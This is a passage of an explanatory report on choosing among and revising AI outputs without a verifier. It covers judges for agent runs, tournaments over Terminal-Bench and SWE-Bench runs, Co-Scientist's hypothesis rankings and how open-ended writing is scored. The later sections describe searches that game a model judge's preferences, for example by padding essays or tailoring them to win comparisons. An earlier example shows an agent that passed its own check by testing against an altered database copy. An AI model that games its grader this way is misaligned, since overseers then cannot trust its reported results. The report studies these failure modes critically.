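Reasoning models rarely change their answer when they check it within a single attempt. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models and found that most of their reflection after a first answer confirmed it, and that they reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared answers given with and without reasoning, and found that full reasoning often led to the same wrong answer the model gave without it.

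However, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected them, including some without special training in long reasoning. An inserted slip may be easier to catch than a model's own mistake, because it doesn't come from the model's own misunderstanding. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one did. It offers the related explanation that a strong model makes fewer simple slips, so the errors that remain tend to be deeper.

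Most of these experiments replace one answer with its revision. The objection applies less to proof search, because most first drafts of a hard proof are wrong, so revision has few correct proofs to ruin. The search also keeps several proofs, so a bad revision does harm only if the grader rates it higher. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) applies the same idea to problems with short answers by having a model critique and repair several attempts separately before a majority vote.

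## Choosing among long agent runs

An agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs a command, edits a file or searches the web, reads the result, and decides what to do next. A run, also called a trajectory or rollout, is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. When an agent attempts the same task several times, each run is a candidate.

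Much of the evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as making a database query faster. Hidden tests then check whether the agent succeeded.

### What changes when a candidate is a run

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes web-research runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens each, too long for a judge to read eight of them in one prompt.

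Long agent runs are also expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) on October 1, 2026, and used about 270,000 tokens, six minutes and $0.50 per task. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.07 per task, so five runs of one task would cost about $15. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that three runs of Kimi K2.6 on every Terminal-Bench task cost $91.65 and gained 4.8 points over a single run, while one run of a better proprietary model cost $65. Shortening the agent's context as it worked cut the cost of the three runs to $58.01.

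Two runs also can't be merged the way Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) merges solutions. The result of a run is often a changed set of files or a configured server, and each command depends on the state left by earlier ones. A record spliced together from two runs would describe a sequence of events that never happened. The model can only choose one run, or start a new one with notes from the old ones.

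But a run often contains evidence that a written proof lacks, such as error messages and test results, which come from the computer rather than the model. A judge can read this evidence, though it is only as good as the checks the agent chose to run.

### An average instead of a single rating

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a method that uses an ordinary language model, not specially trained as a judge, to choose among runs. Despite its name, the method is verifier-free by this report's definition.

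The judge reads the task and two runs, and rates each run from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct). A standard judge's score is the single most likely rating. Kwok and colleagues instead use the probability that the judge assigns to every possible rating, and take the average:

R = Σ p(g) × g,

where p(g) is the probability of rating g.

Suppose a judge rates runs on a scale from 1 to 5. For run A, it assigns a probability of 60% to a 5 and 40% to a 4. For run B, it assigns 55% to a 5, 35% to a 4 and 10% to a 3. A standard judge, which uses only the most likely rating, would give both runs a 5. The probability-weighted averages are 4.6 for A and 4.45 for B, so A ranks slightly higher.

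The method rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1, giving 0.90 and 0.86, and uses them as strengths in the Bradley-Terry model. A then has a 50.9% probability of beating B. Since the strengths differ by at most 1, this probability never exceeds 73%, even when one run has the highest possible rating and the other has the lowest. Within that range, the probability rises almost linearly with the difference in strength, so adding up these probabilities over many comparisons is nearly the same as adding up differences in rating.

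Kwok and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two attempts at the database task, which asks for a faster query with the same output. In the correct run, the agent waited five minutes for the slow original query to finish, then compared the two outputs. In the failed run, it gave up waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database so that the old query would finish, and compared against the output from that copy. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliably noticed the flaw but described it as minor.

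| Score, over 100 judgements | Correct run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average rating, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average rating, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The average picks the correct run more often, but it also picks the wrong run in some cases that the standard judge calls ties. The standard judge never preferred the failed run, so repeating its judgement enough times would also have found the correct one. The average gets more information from each call, which matters when each call includes two long runs.

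### Splitting the judgement and repeating it

The full score averages R over several criteria and repetitions. For coding tasks, the three criteria are whether the run meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs contain no signs of failure.

Kwok and colleagues tested each part on 200 Terminal-Bench runs, measuring how often the correct run in a pair scored higher than the failed one. Repeating the judgement 16 times raised this from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gains shrank as more judgements were added, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to the judge making the same mistakes on the harder pairs. Each of the three criteria alone achieved between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together achieved 78.3%. Judging separate aspects also improved Guan and Du's tournaments, by more than the two or three points here.

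Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. As a workaround, GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis of each pair of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it before rating them. With 16 repetitions, this reached 81.2%, compared with 79.1% for GPT-5.5's own ratings and 77.5% for Gemini's ratings without the analysis. Giving Gemini the analysis probably helped more than further repetition would have.

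### The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament

Comparing every pair among 20 runs takes 190 comparisons, each of which may need several criteria and repetitions. The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament uses fewer:

1. It arranges the runs in a random ring and compares each run with its two neighbours. Every run appears once as the first of the pair and once as the second, which tends to cancel a preference for either position.
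2. The k runs with the best results become pivots.
3. It compares every other run with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Each comparison of two runs, A and B, adds the probability that A wins to A's total and the remainder to B's. The run with the highest average per comparison wins.

With N runs and k pivots, this takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 74 for 20 runs and three pivots. Step 3 skips pairs already compared in the ring.

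The table shows Kwok and colleagues' results with 20 runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. V1 is Singh and colleagues' method, which pairs candidates that have similar scores.

| Method | Comparisons in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, best result | 7,000 | 65.9% |
| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
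| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Each task is worth 1.1 points, so the best V1 result and the nine-pivot tournament differ by about one task. Comparing the runs under any schedule raised the score by at least 12 points, while the choice of schedule added less than three.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested the tournament on 128 ordinary solutions per problem instead of agent runs. Their own method, SCORPIO, which rates solutions in random groups of four, had a peak accuracy 8 points higher than the tournament's on HMMT and matched it on LiveCodeBench with two-thirds of the compute. However, they gave the tournament only one criterion, so it couldn't benefit from judging several criteria separately.

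### Results in coding, medicine and robotics

In the main Terminal-Bench test, GPT-5.5 made five runs per task and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them. A single run succeeded 83.1% of the time, the chosen run 86.5%, and a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. The method therefore closed 38% of the gap between a single run and perfect selection, a gain of about three tasks. The judge was an older model than the agent, so a useful judge doesn't have to be the strongest model available.

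SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs. For each bug, the method chose among three runs, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models fixed 76.1% of the bugs on average. The method's choices fixed 78.2%, and picking a successful run whenever there was one would have fixed 84.4%. Always using Claude Opus 4.5 would have fixed 76.8%, so running three agents and a judge fixed seven more bugs than running Opus alone.

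MedAgentBench tests agents on tasks in a simulated patient records system. With five Claude Opus 4.8 runs per task, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

The robotics test measures the judge alone. The judge compares two videos of a robot attempting the same instruction and picks the attempt that made more progress. Qwen 3.6 35B was right on 87.4% of 500 pairs using average ratings and on 70.8% using single ratings. RoboReward-8B, the best of the reward models trained on robot data that Kwok and colleagues tested, reached 81.4%.

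### Summarising runs and reusing them

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, also choose among runs, but they first shorten them and then use them to guide new ones. A single model does all the work:

1. The agent makes 16 independent runs, each in its own container, an isolated copy of the working environment.
2. The model summarises each run, recording its main ideas, decisions, progress and failures.
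3. A knockout tournament compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until four are left.
4. The agent makes 16 new runs in fresh containers, after reading the four summaries.
5. The model summarises the new runs, and a second tournament picks one.

The two tournaments take 27 matches, or 216 votes. This is a small amount of work compared with the runs themselves, which took Claude Opus 4.5 about 890 steps per software bug.

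The judge chose better from summaries than from full runs. Comparing two summaries at a time also worked better than comparing 4, 8 or 16. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) had found that judging a whole list of runs together worked best, so the ideal group size probably depends on the model and on how long each entry is.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified: single run | Final choice | Pass@16 of first runs | Terminal-Bench 2.0: single run | Final choice | Pass@16 of first runs |
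|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 47.0% | 59.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.6% | 86.0% | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 75.6% | 83.4% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 37.9% | 48.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 69.8% | 79.0% | 31.3% | 38.6% | 51.1% |

The procedure closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap between a single run and pass@16, mostly through selection. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, picking one of the first 16 runs by tournament reached 73.6% on SWE-Bench Verified and 54.6% on Terminal-Bench. The second round of runs and the second tournament added about two points on each. A tournament among 32 independent runs would be a fairer comparison, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

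Reusing summaries of earlier runs improved the average run. On 100 of the software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average success rate was 69.9% without reuse. It rose to 70.9% when each new run started from one earlier summary, to 75.1% with four random summaries, and to 78.1% with the four that won the tournament. The new runs were also much shorter, with Claude Opus 4.5 averaging 14 steps per bug, down from 41.

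Claude Opus 4.5's new runs fixed the bug 99.2% of the time when all four summaries described successful runs, compared with 0.1% when none did. Kim and colleagues conclude that the quality of the summaries drives the result. But much of this contrast must come from the bugs themselves, because an easy bug produces both good summaries and successful new runs. The test comparing random summaries with selected ones is better evidence, and it showed a difference of two to three points.

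As in RSA, the population narrowed. The number of bugs that all 16 of Claude Opus 4.5's runs fixed rose from 209 to 350, but the number that none fixed rose from 73 to 94, so its pass@16 fell from 85.4% to 81.2%. The new runs solved a few tasks that the first 16 had all failed, including five on Terminal-Bench. Some of these successes could be luck. If an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, 16 runs will all fail 72% of the time, and the next 16 will include a success 28% of the time.

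The models judged runs more accurately on Terminal-Bench than on the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. In the first tournament, when a pair contained one successful and one failed run, the four models that Kim and colleagues analysed picked the successful one 78–82% of the time on Terminal-Bench and 61–67% on SWE-Bench Verified. Kim and colleagues suggest that terminal runs show more directly whether a command worked, while a bug fix has to pass tests that the agent never sees. In the second tournament on SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 48% of the time, which is about chance.

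### Reading only the relevant parts

A summary can leave out the detail needed to choose between two runs. Lee and colleagues avoid this with AggAgent, an agent that reads finished runs through search tools. It first looks at all the final answers, then searches individual runs for keywords and opens specific steps to check them. Finally, it writes its own answer. It can merge the runs this way because the tasks are research questions, whose results are text.

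With eight runs per question, AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the runs, compared with 41% for summarising every run. It raised GLM-4.7-Flash's average score on six benchmarks from 30.0 to 47.9, compared with 42.6 for merging only the final answers and 41.2 for merging summaries. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, the same model scored 27% with one run, 56% with AggAgent and 59% at pass@8. AggAgent closed nearly all of the selection gap there, perhaps because a correct answer is easy to confirm once a run has found the right page.

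AggAgent exceeded pass@8 on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, when it used a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, to read GLM-4.7-Flash's runs. It therefore correctly answered some questions that all eight runs had got wrong. It may have combined partial findings from the runs, but the stronger model could also have drawn on its own knowledge.

A judge can also use fewer tokens by reading runs before they finish. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) judges groups of runs on SWE-Bench Verified from their early steps, using a rubric adapted to each group. With Nemotron 3 Ultra and a budget of 20 steps, it beat the best method that read complete runs by 1.4 points and used 84.7% fewer tokens. With its best settings, it closed about half of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one.

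### The gap that remains

Stronger agents haven't removed the need for selection, but their large gains from pass@1 to pass@5 on Terminal-Bench 4 (13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1) come partly from how the benchmark is built. Terminal-Bench removed tasks that every latest-generation model solved in all five attempts, which widens the average gap because extra attempts can't improve the score on those tasks. It also fixed 19 tasks and changed the agents' environment, so version 4 scores aren't comparable with version 2 scores. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* is 67.2%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro.

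More judging closes only part of the gap to pass@8. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro make eight runs for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and rate summaries of them in random groups of four. The accuracy of the chosen run levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. As in their other tests, further rounds didn't remove the remaining bias. The summaries may be partly responsible, since more rating can't recover details they omit. A test in which the judge could open the original runs, as it can in AggAgent, would show how much using summaries lowers accuracy.

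Even perfect selection among independent runs has limits. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used a checker to score every attempt at 12 long tasks, including writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. Adding more independent agents and keeping the best result soon stopped helping. Ten teams of ten agents did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, so how the agents worked together mattered as well as the choice among their results.

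### When actions can't be undone

All of these methods assume that a rejected run has no lasting effects. This is true in a container, which the system can delete, and for a bug fix, which changes the real code only when someone applies the chosen patch, but not for an agent that sends emails, makes payments or edits live records. If five agents each order the same medication for a patient, choosing the best run afterwards doesn't cancel the other four orders. MedAgentBench avoids the problem because its patient records are simulated.

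One way to avoid this is to choose between actions before carrying any of them out. Kwok and colleagues had an agent propose several actions at each step and carry out only the one their method rated highest. Going from one proposal to nine raised the success rate from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent doesn't have to repeat the task, but its actions are harder to judge than finished runs because the judge has to rate each one without seeing its result.

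Another approach is to simulate the runs. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), a model predicts what each action would return, and the agent works from those predictions. Simulated actions that would change data never reach the real environment. The simulator scores the predicted outcomes and selects the best candidate. With GPT-5.4, going from one simulated run to 16 raised success from 52.3% to 65.3% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. However, a plan may look good only because the simulator predicted the wrong response.

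Kwok and colleagues also suggest showing users the score of an unfinished run, so that they can pause it or roll it back before it does lasting damage. On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between the score and the number of steps taken was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. The score tends to rise in both kinds of run, so a rising score is weak evidence that the next action is safe.

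## Scientific hypotheses and long-form writing

A judge can read the error messages and test results in the record of an agent's run. A new scientific hypothesis has no such evidence because nobody has run the experiment yet, and running it may take months. No experiment can settle which version of an essay or story is better, and readers can disagree. In both cases, a search can produce and revise far more candidates than anyone can check.

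The main example is Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. Google first presented it in February 2025. The version described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) consists of several agents, each with its own role, that all run on Google's Gemini models.

### One hypothesis through the system

One test of Co-Scientist concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Some mobile pieces of bacterial DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), make their own shells. They occur in many bacterial species, which puzzled researchers because each phage can infect only a narrow range of bacteria. One possible explanation is that the shells attach to the tails of different phages.

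A scientist enters the question in ordinary language and can add constraints or ideas. A hypothesis such as the one about tails then goes through these steps:

1. The Generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a peer reviewer would, and can search the web.
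3. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the search covers different explanations.
4. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates, and updates their Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses as in chess.
5. The Evolution agent refines or combines the top-ranked hypotheses. It might, for example, merge the idea about tails with another about how the shells and tails meet. The results are new hypotheses, which the system reviews and ranks in turn.
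6. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the debates and the tournament, passes them on to improve later work, and writes the final proposal.

A supervisor agent divides the computation among the other agents, which can work in parallel. The first ideas appear within 15 minutes, according to Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, and the ranking and rewriting continue for hours or days.

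Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against published papers and data, including the ChEMBL database of drug-like molecules and the UniProt database of proteins. These checks can reveal that a hypothesis contradicts known results, but they can't confirm one that nobody has tested, so the search is still verifier-free. The outside information does seem to matter. When Gottweis and colleagues examined the system's parts separately, they found that web search kept the Reflection agent from passing ideas that looked new but were implausible. Debates improved the ranking and reduced the judge's preference for one position in the prompt.

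Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its earlier programs for playing Go and the video game StarCraft. The rules of those games determine the winner, so a program that keeps winning is better at the game. But a language model picks the winner in the hypothesis tournament, so a hypothesis can rise in the ranking by being more persuasive.

### Ratings that rise with compute

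Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, to find out whether more computation helps. They divided each run into ten equal periods and recorded both the highest rating and the ten best hypotheses' average rating in each period. Both figures, averaged over all the goals, kept rising to the end.

This shows that the model rates its later hypotheses above its earlier ones. The later hypotheses may be better, or they may only match the judge's preferences more closely. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system doesn't directly optimise the rating. But it does so indirectly, because the Evolution agent starts from the top-ranked hypotheses and the Meta-review agent passes on lessons from wins and losses.

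A search guided by a judge's preferences can lose accuracy, as OpenDeepThink did on Humanity's Last Exam. Duel-Evolve became more accurate on school mathematics, where the judge can recheck each step, but rechecking steps cannot establish whether an untested hypothesis is true.

Gottweis and colleagues then took 15 difficult goals that seven biomedical researchers had written, along with each researcher's best guess at a solution. They entered these guesses in the tournament with Co-Scientist's hypotheses and answers from five other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually rated well above the other models' answers and the researchers' guesses. Co-Scientist could also raise the rating of a researcher's guess by rewriting it.

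A Gemini model judged all the hypotheses, so any bias toward its own family's writing would favour Co-Scientist over the researchers and most of the other models. The comparison also set the researchers' guesses against hypotheses that Co-Scientist had revised many times using that judge's feedback. Two of the newer reasoning models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, scored fairly close to Co-Scientist with much less computation. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and a current model might match the results of that long search in one attempt.

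A stricter comparison would give one Gemini model the same literature tools, let it write as many independent hypotheses as Co-Scientist does, and have outside experts judge each system's top choice. Any difference would then come from the debates and rewriting rather than from the tools or the number of attempts.

### What the experts preferred

In a small expert evaluation, the researchers who had set 11 of the 15 goals ranked outputs from Co-Scientist, two Gemini 2.0 models and o1 without knowing which system had produced each one. They also rated each output's novelty and impact from 1 to 5. Co-Scientist came first on all three measures, with an average rank of 2.36 and average ratings of 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

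Co-Scientist's first place in average rank is weak evidence that the experts preferred it. If they had ranked the four systems at random, each system's expected average would have been 2.5. Co-Scientist averaged 2.36, and the other three averaged about 2.55, assuming no ties. With 11 random rankings, an average would typically differ from 2.5 by about 0.34, more than twice Co-Scientist's margin of 0.14. The experts' preferences therefore don't contradict the ratings, but they give little support to the large lead that the ratings show.

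Gottweis and colleagues describe these as subjective assessments rather than ground truth. Even a clear preference would not have shown whether the hypotheses were correct, since neither rating scale measures correctness. An expert can recognise a novel and important idea without knowing how the experiment will turn out.

### Leukaemia and liver drugs

Laboratory experiments provide the missing outside check. The first set concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might work against it, and experts chose which ones to test in the laboratory. Several drugs and combinations selectively killed leukaemia cells at concentrations relevant to treatment.

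Experts chose which drugs to test, so the result doesn't measure the system's own ranking. It is closer to pass@N than to the accuracy of a final choice, because it shows that the list contained drugs that worked in the laboratory and that the experts could find some of them. To show that the search did better than a specialist reading the same papers, the researchers would also have needed to test drugs chosen another way.

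Gary Peltz's team at Stanford tested 25 drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The team used organoids, which are small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that five of the drugs significantly reduced fibrosis. Three were already known to do so, and Co-Scientist had recommended the other two. One of those two, vorinostat, is an approved cancer drug. It reduced by 91% certain structural changes that a scar-promoting signal causes in the cells' DNA packaging.

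Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs in all, and Peltz had picked two others for comparison. Two of Co-Scientist's three worked, and neither of Peltz's did. Peltz had chosen targets with more published support, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, so the amount of earlier evidence was a poor guide here. But five drugs is a tiny sample. If exactly two of the five work, and Co-Scientist and Peltz are equally good at choosing, there is a 30% chance that both are among Co-Scientist's three.

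Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics objected that the recommended drugs were already well established as fibrosis treatments in research, and said, "There is nothing new here." Kowatek also reports Peltz's reply that the system's choices had worked and the better-supported ones had not.

The reply answers a different question from the one O'Reilly raised. A drug that researchers have already studied for a disease may well be a good choice, but then the system has selected a promising lead from the literature rather than proposed a new treatment. That would still be useful, since someone has to decide which of many published leads to test first.

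Organoid results are also several steps from a treatment. Peltz's team still had to find out whether vorinostat could reduce established fibrosis. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis specific enough to test for a broader discovery, and recommends tying each piece of evidence to a limited claim. Here the limited claim is that vorinostat reduced fibrosis in laboratory-grown human liver tissue.

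### The phage tails

The bacterial experiment tests selection more directly because the researchers already knew the answer, and the system ranked its hypotheses before anyone compared them with that answer. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out how cf-PICIs spread. They chose this question so that they could check the system's work, as Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Confirming a hypothesis of this kind could otherwise have taken years.

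Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the researchers' finding that the shells use the tails of different phages. They had kept the result unpublished while a patent was pending, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), so the model couldn't have read it. The team also examined the other four hypotheses in the top five, and reports in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some opened new lines of research in its laboratories.

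But the researchers had given the system an important clue, their own 2023 paper, which showed that these elements steal phage tails. At the time they thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Later they found it could also use tails floating outside cells. Kowatek suggests that the system may have reached the right answer simply by overlooking the assumed limit that had held the researchers back.

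Penadés accepts that the pieces were available: "Everything was already published, but in different bits." Penadés sees putting them together as the achievement, and other AI systems the team tried did not manage it. Some failed even when they had the paper describing the answer. This makes it less likely that the question was easy, but those systems also differed from Co-Scientist in their underlying models and tools, so their failure doesn't show that the tournament was the reason Co-Scientist succeeded.

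A single question also can't give a success rate. A system that ranked the right hypothesis first on one question in five would pass a single test 20% of the time. The design is worth repeating, and laboratories with unpublished results could give the system many such questions and count how often it ranked the confirmed explanation first or in the top five. They could also measure its selection gap, which is how often it wrote the right explanation but ranked another one higher. Neither the rising ratings nor the drug experiments can measure this gap.

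### Other ways to rank research ideas

Later systems for generating research ideas use similar tournaments. In *EvoScientist* (2026), one agent proposes, reviews and refines ideas in a branching search, then ranks them by Elo rating on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, none of which measures whether an idea will turn out to be right.

EvoScientist also keeps a memory of research directions that proved feasible or failed in earlier work, and retrieves the most similar entries for each new goal. This gives the search some evidence that doesn't come from the judge. The evidence is more useful the more closely the earlier goals resemble the new one. But a direction can fail more because it was poorly executed than because the idea was poor, so a search that avoids everything resembling a past failure could permanently discard good ideas.

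*EvoSci* (2026) evaluates its ideas on ten open research topics with two kinds of model judgement. In the first, several simulated reviewers assess an idea and another agent combines their reviews, as at an academic conference. In the second, a model is told that a top AI conference accepted one of two ideas and rejected the other, and the idea it picks as the accepted one gets a point. Because the model has to pick one, this method produces a ranking even when the two ideas are equally weak. The model also has to predict what reviewers would like, and reviewers judge a finished paper partly on its results, which an untested idea doesn't have.

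HypoAgents, the system described in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025), uses a model to judge each round's hypotheses against the abstract of a published paper on the same question. It measures progress by the gap between the hypotheses' average Elo rating and the abstract's. Because the abstract stays fixed, this is more informative than a tournament among the system's own hypotheses, where a rising rating can only show improvement on earlier ones.

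However, the judge is still only comparing texts. The abstract reports the actual results of someone's work, which may be modest or awkward, while a hypothesis can include any predicted result. If a hypothesis beats the abstract, the judge found it more appealing than a real finding, but it may still be false.

HypoAgents also tracks entropy, a measure of how evenly the system spreads its belief over the competing hypotheses:

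H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the probability it gives to hypothesis i. With four hypotheses at 25% each, H is 2 bits. If one rises to 97% and the others fall to 1%, H drops to about 0.24 bits. Ideally this happens because evidence has eliminated the weaker hypotheses. But the formula gives the same 0.24 whichever hypothesis has the 97%, so falling entropy on its own can't distinguish a search that has found the answer from one that has settled too early on a wrong one.

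### Forecasts and research reports

Deep research agents, which search the web at length before writing an answer or a report, face the same problem when the answer can't be checked. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) gives the example of predicting future events. Methods that verify finished answers are of limited use there because no one can yet check which forecast is right.

The paper also criticizes running several agents in parallel and merging their results, because each agent commits to one line of search early and the results are compared only after it has used its whole budget. The paper proposes using some of the computation before agents commit, while the system still has several concrete answers to compare, with the evidence for each. The judge then acts earlier but is no more accurate, so it can mistakenly rule out the right direction before any agent has explored it.

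Researchers can at least check forecasts later, by saving every candidate, waiting for the events, and testing whether the search chose better forecasts than a random pick would have. A report that mixes facts, interpretation and recommendations is harder to grade. Checking each cited fact would catch some errors, but a report can get every fact right and still leave out the most important one.

### Essays, stories and advice

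When answers are open-ended, the designers of a search have to write a definition of "better" for the judge. For example, *ART* (2025) is a framework in which several agents answer the same question and compete in a tournament. Its example settings weight accuracy at 35%, coherence and completeness at 25% each, and relevance at 15%.

Such weights can reward the wrong answer even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a short answer scores 90 for accuracy, 70 for coherence, 60 for completeness and 80 for relevance, for a total of 76. A long, fluent answer with a serious error scores 60, 95, 95 and 90 on the same criteria, so it ranks higher with about 82. Someone asking for medical advice would want the first answer. The problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where completeness can't make up for a wrong result.

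ART's ratings also differ from ordinary Elo ratings in that a winner can lose points, because the formula counts the margin of victory. In a worked example, an agent rated 1600 beats an agent rated 1400 by 85 to 70. The 15-point margin counts as 0.5 + 15/200 = 0.575 of a win. The expected result, given their ratings, was 0.76, so the winner drops about six points. It would have needed a margin of more than 52 to gain any. If it won every match by 15 points, the two ratings would settle only about 53 points apart. Because the ratings depend on the size of the judge's scores, ART loses part of the advantage of pairwise comparison, which is that nobody has to calibrate those scores.

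A search can also exploit a judge's preferences even when there is no error in the weights. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and a bonus for length, and that the two vary equally and independently among the candidates. The top-scoring answer out of 16 will then be, on average, 1.25 standard deviations both better and longer than a typical one. If the judge ignored length, the chosen answer would be 1.77 standard deviations better on average. One round of selection therefore still improves quality, but it also adds some padding.

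Repeated rewriting is riskier because a model may soon run out of ways to improve an essay, but it can always make it longer, more emphatic or more like whatever won the last comparison. The ratings can then keep rising while readers see no improvement. Essays lack an answer key like the one Guan and Du used to confirm that accuracy barely changed when they added a preference for concise solutions to their tournament.

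The opposite problem occurs when the candidates are too similar for selection to help, as with the open-ended answers from small models. Sampling more drafts of a story may also give too little variety, and pushing the model to vary them makes the outcome depend more on the judge's preferences.

Nothing that happens later shows which of two stories was better, and a person who follows one piece of advice never learns where the other would have led. The closest thing to an outside check is human readers who don't know how each text was produced. They would need to compare the search's choice with a random draft from the same pool, to isolate the value of selection, and with a draft of similar length, to rule out the possibility that they prefer it only because it is longer. Grading the result with the search's own judge would only show that the search had found text that judge scores highly.
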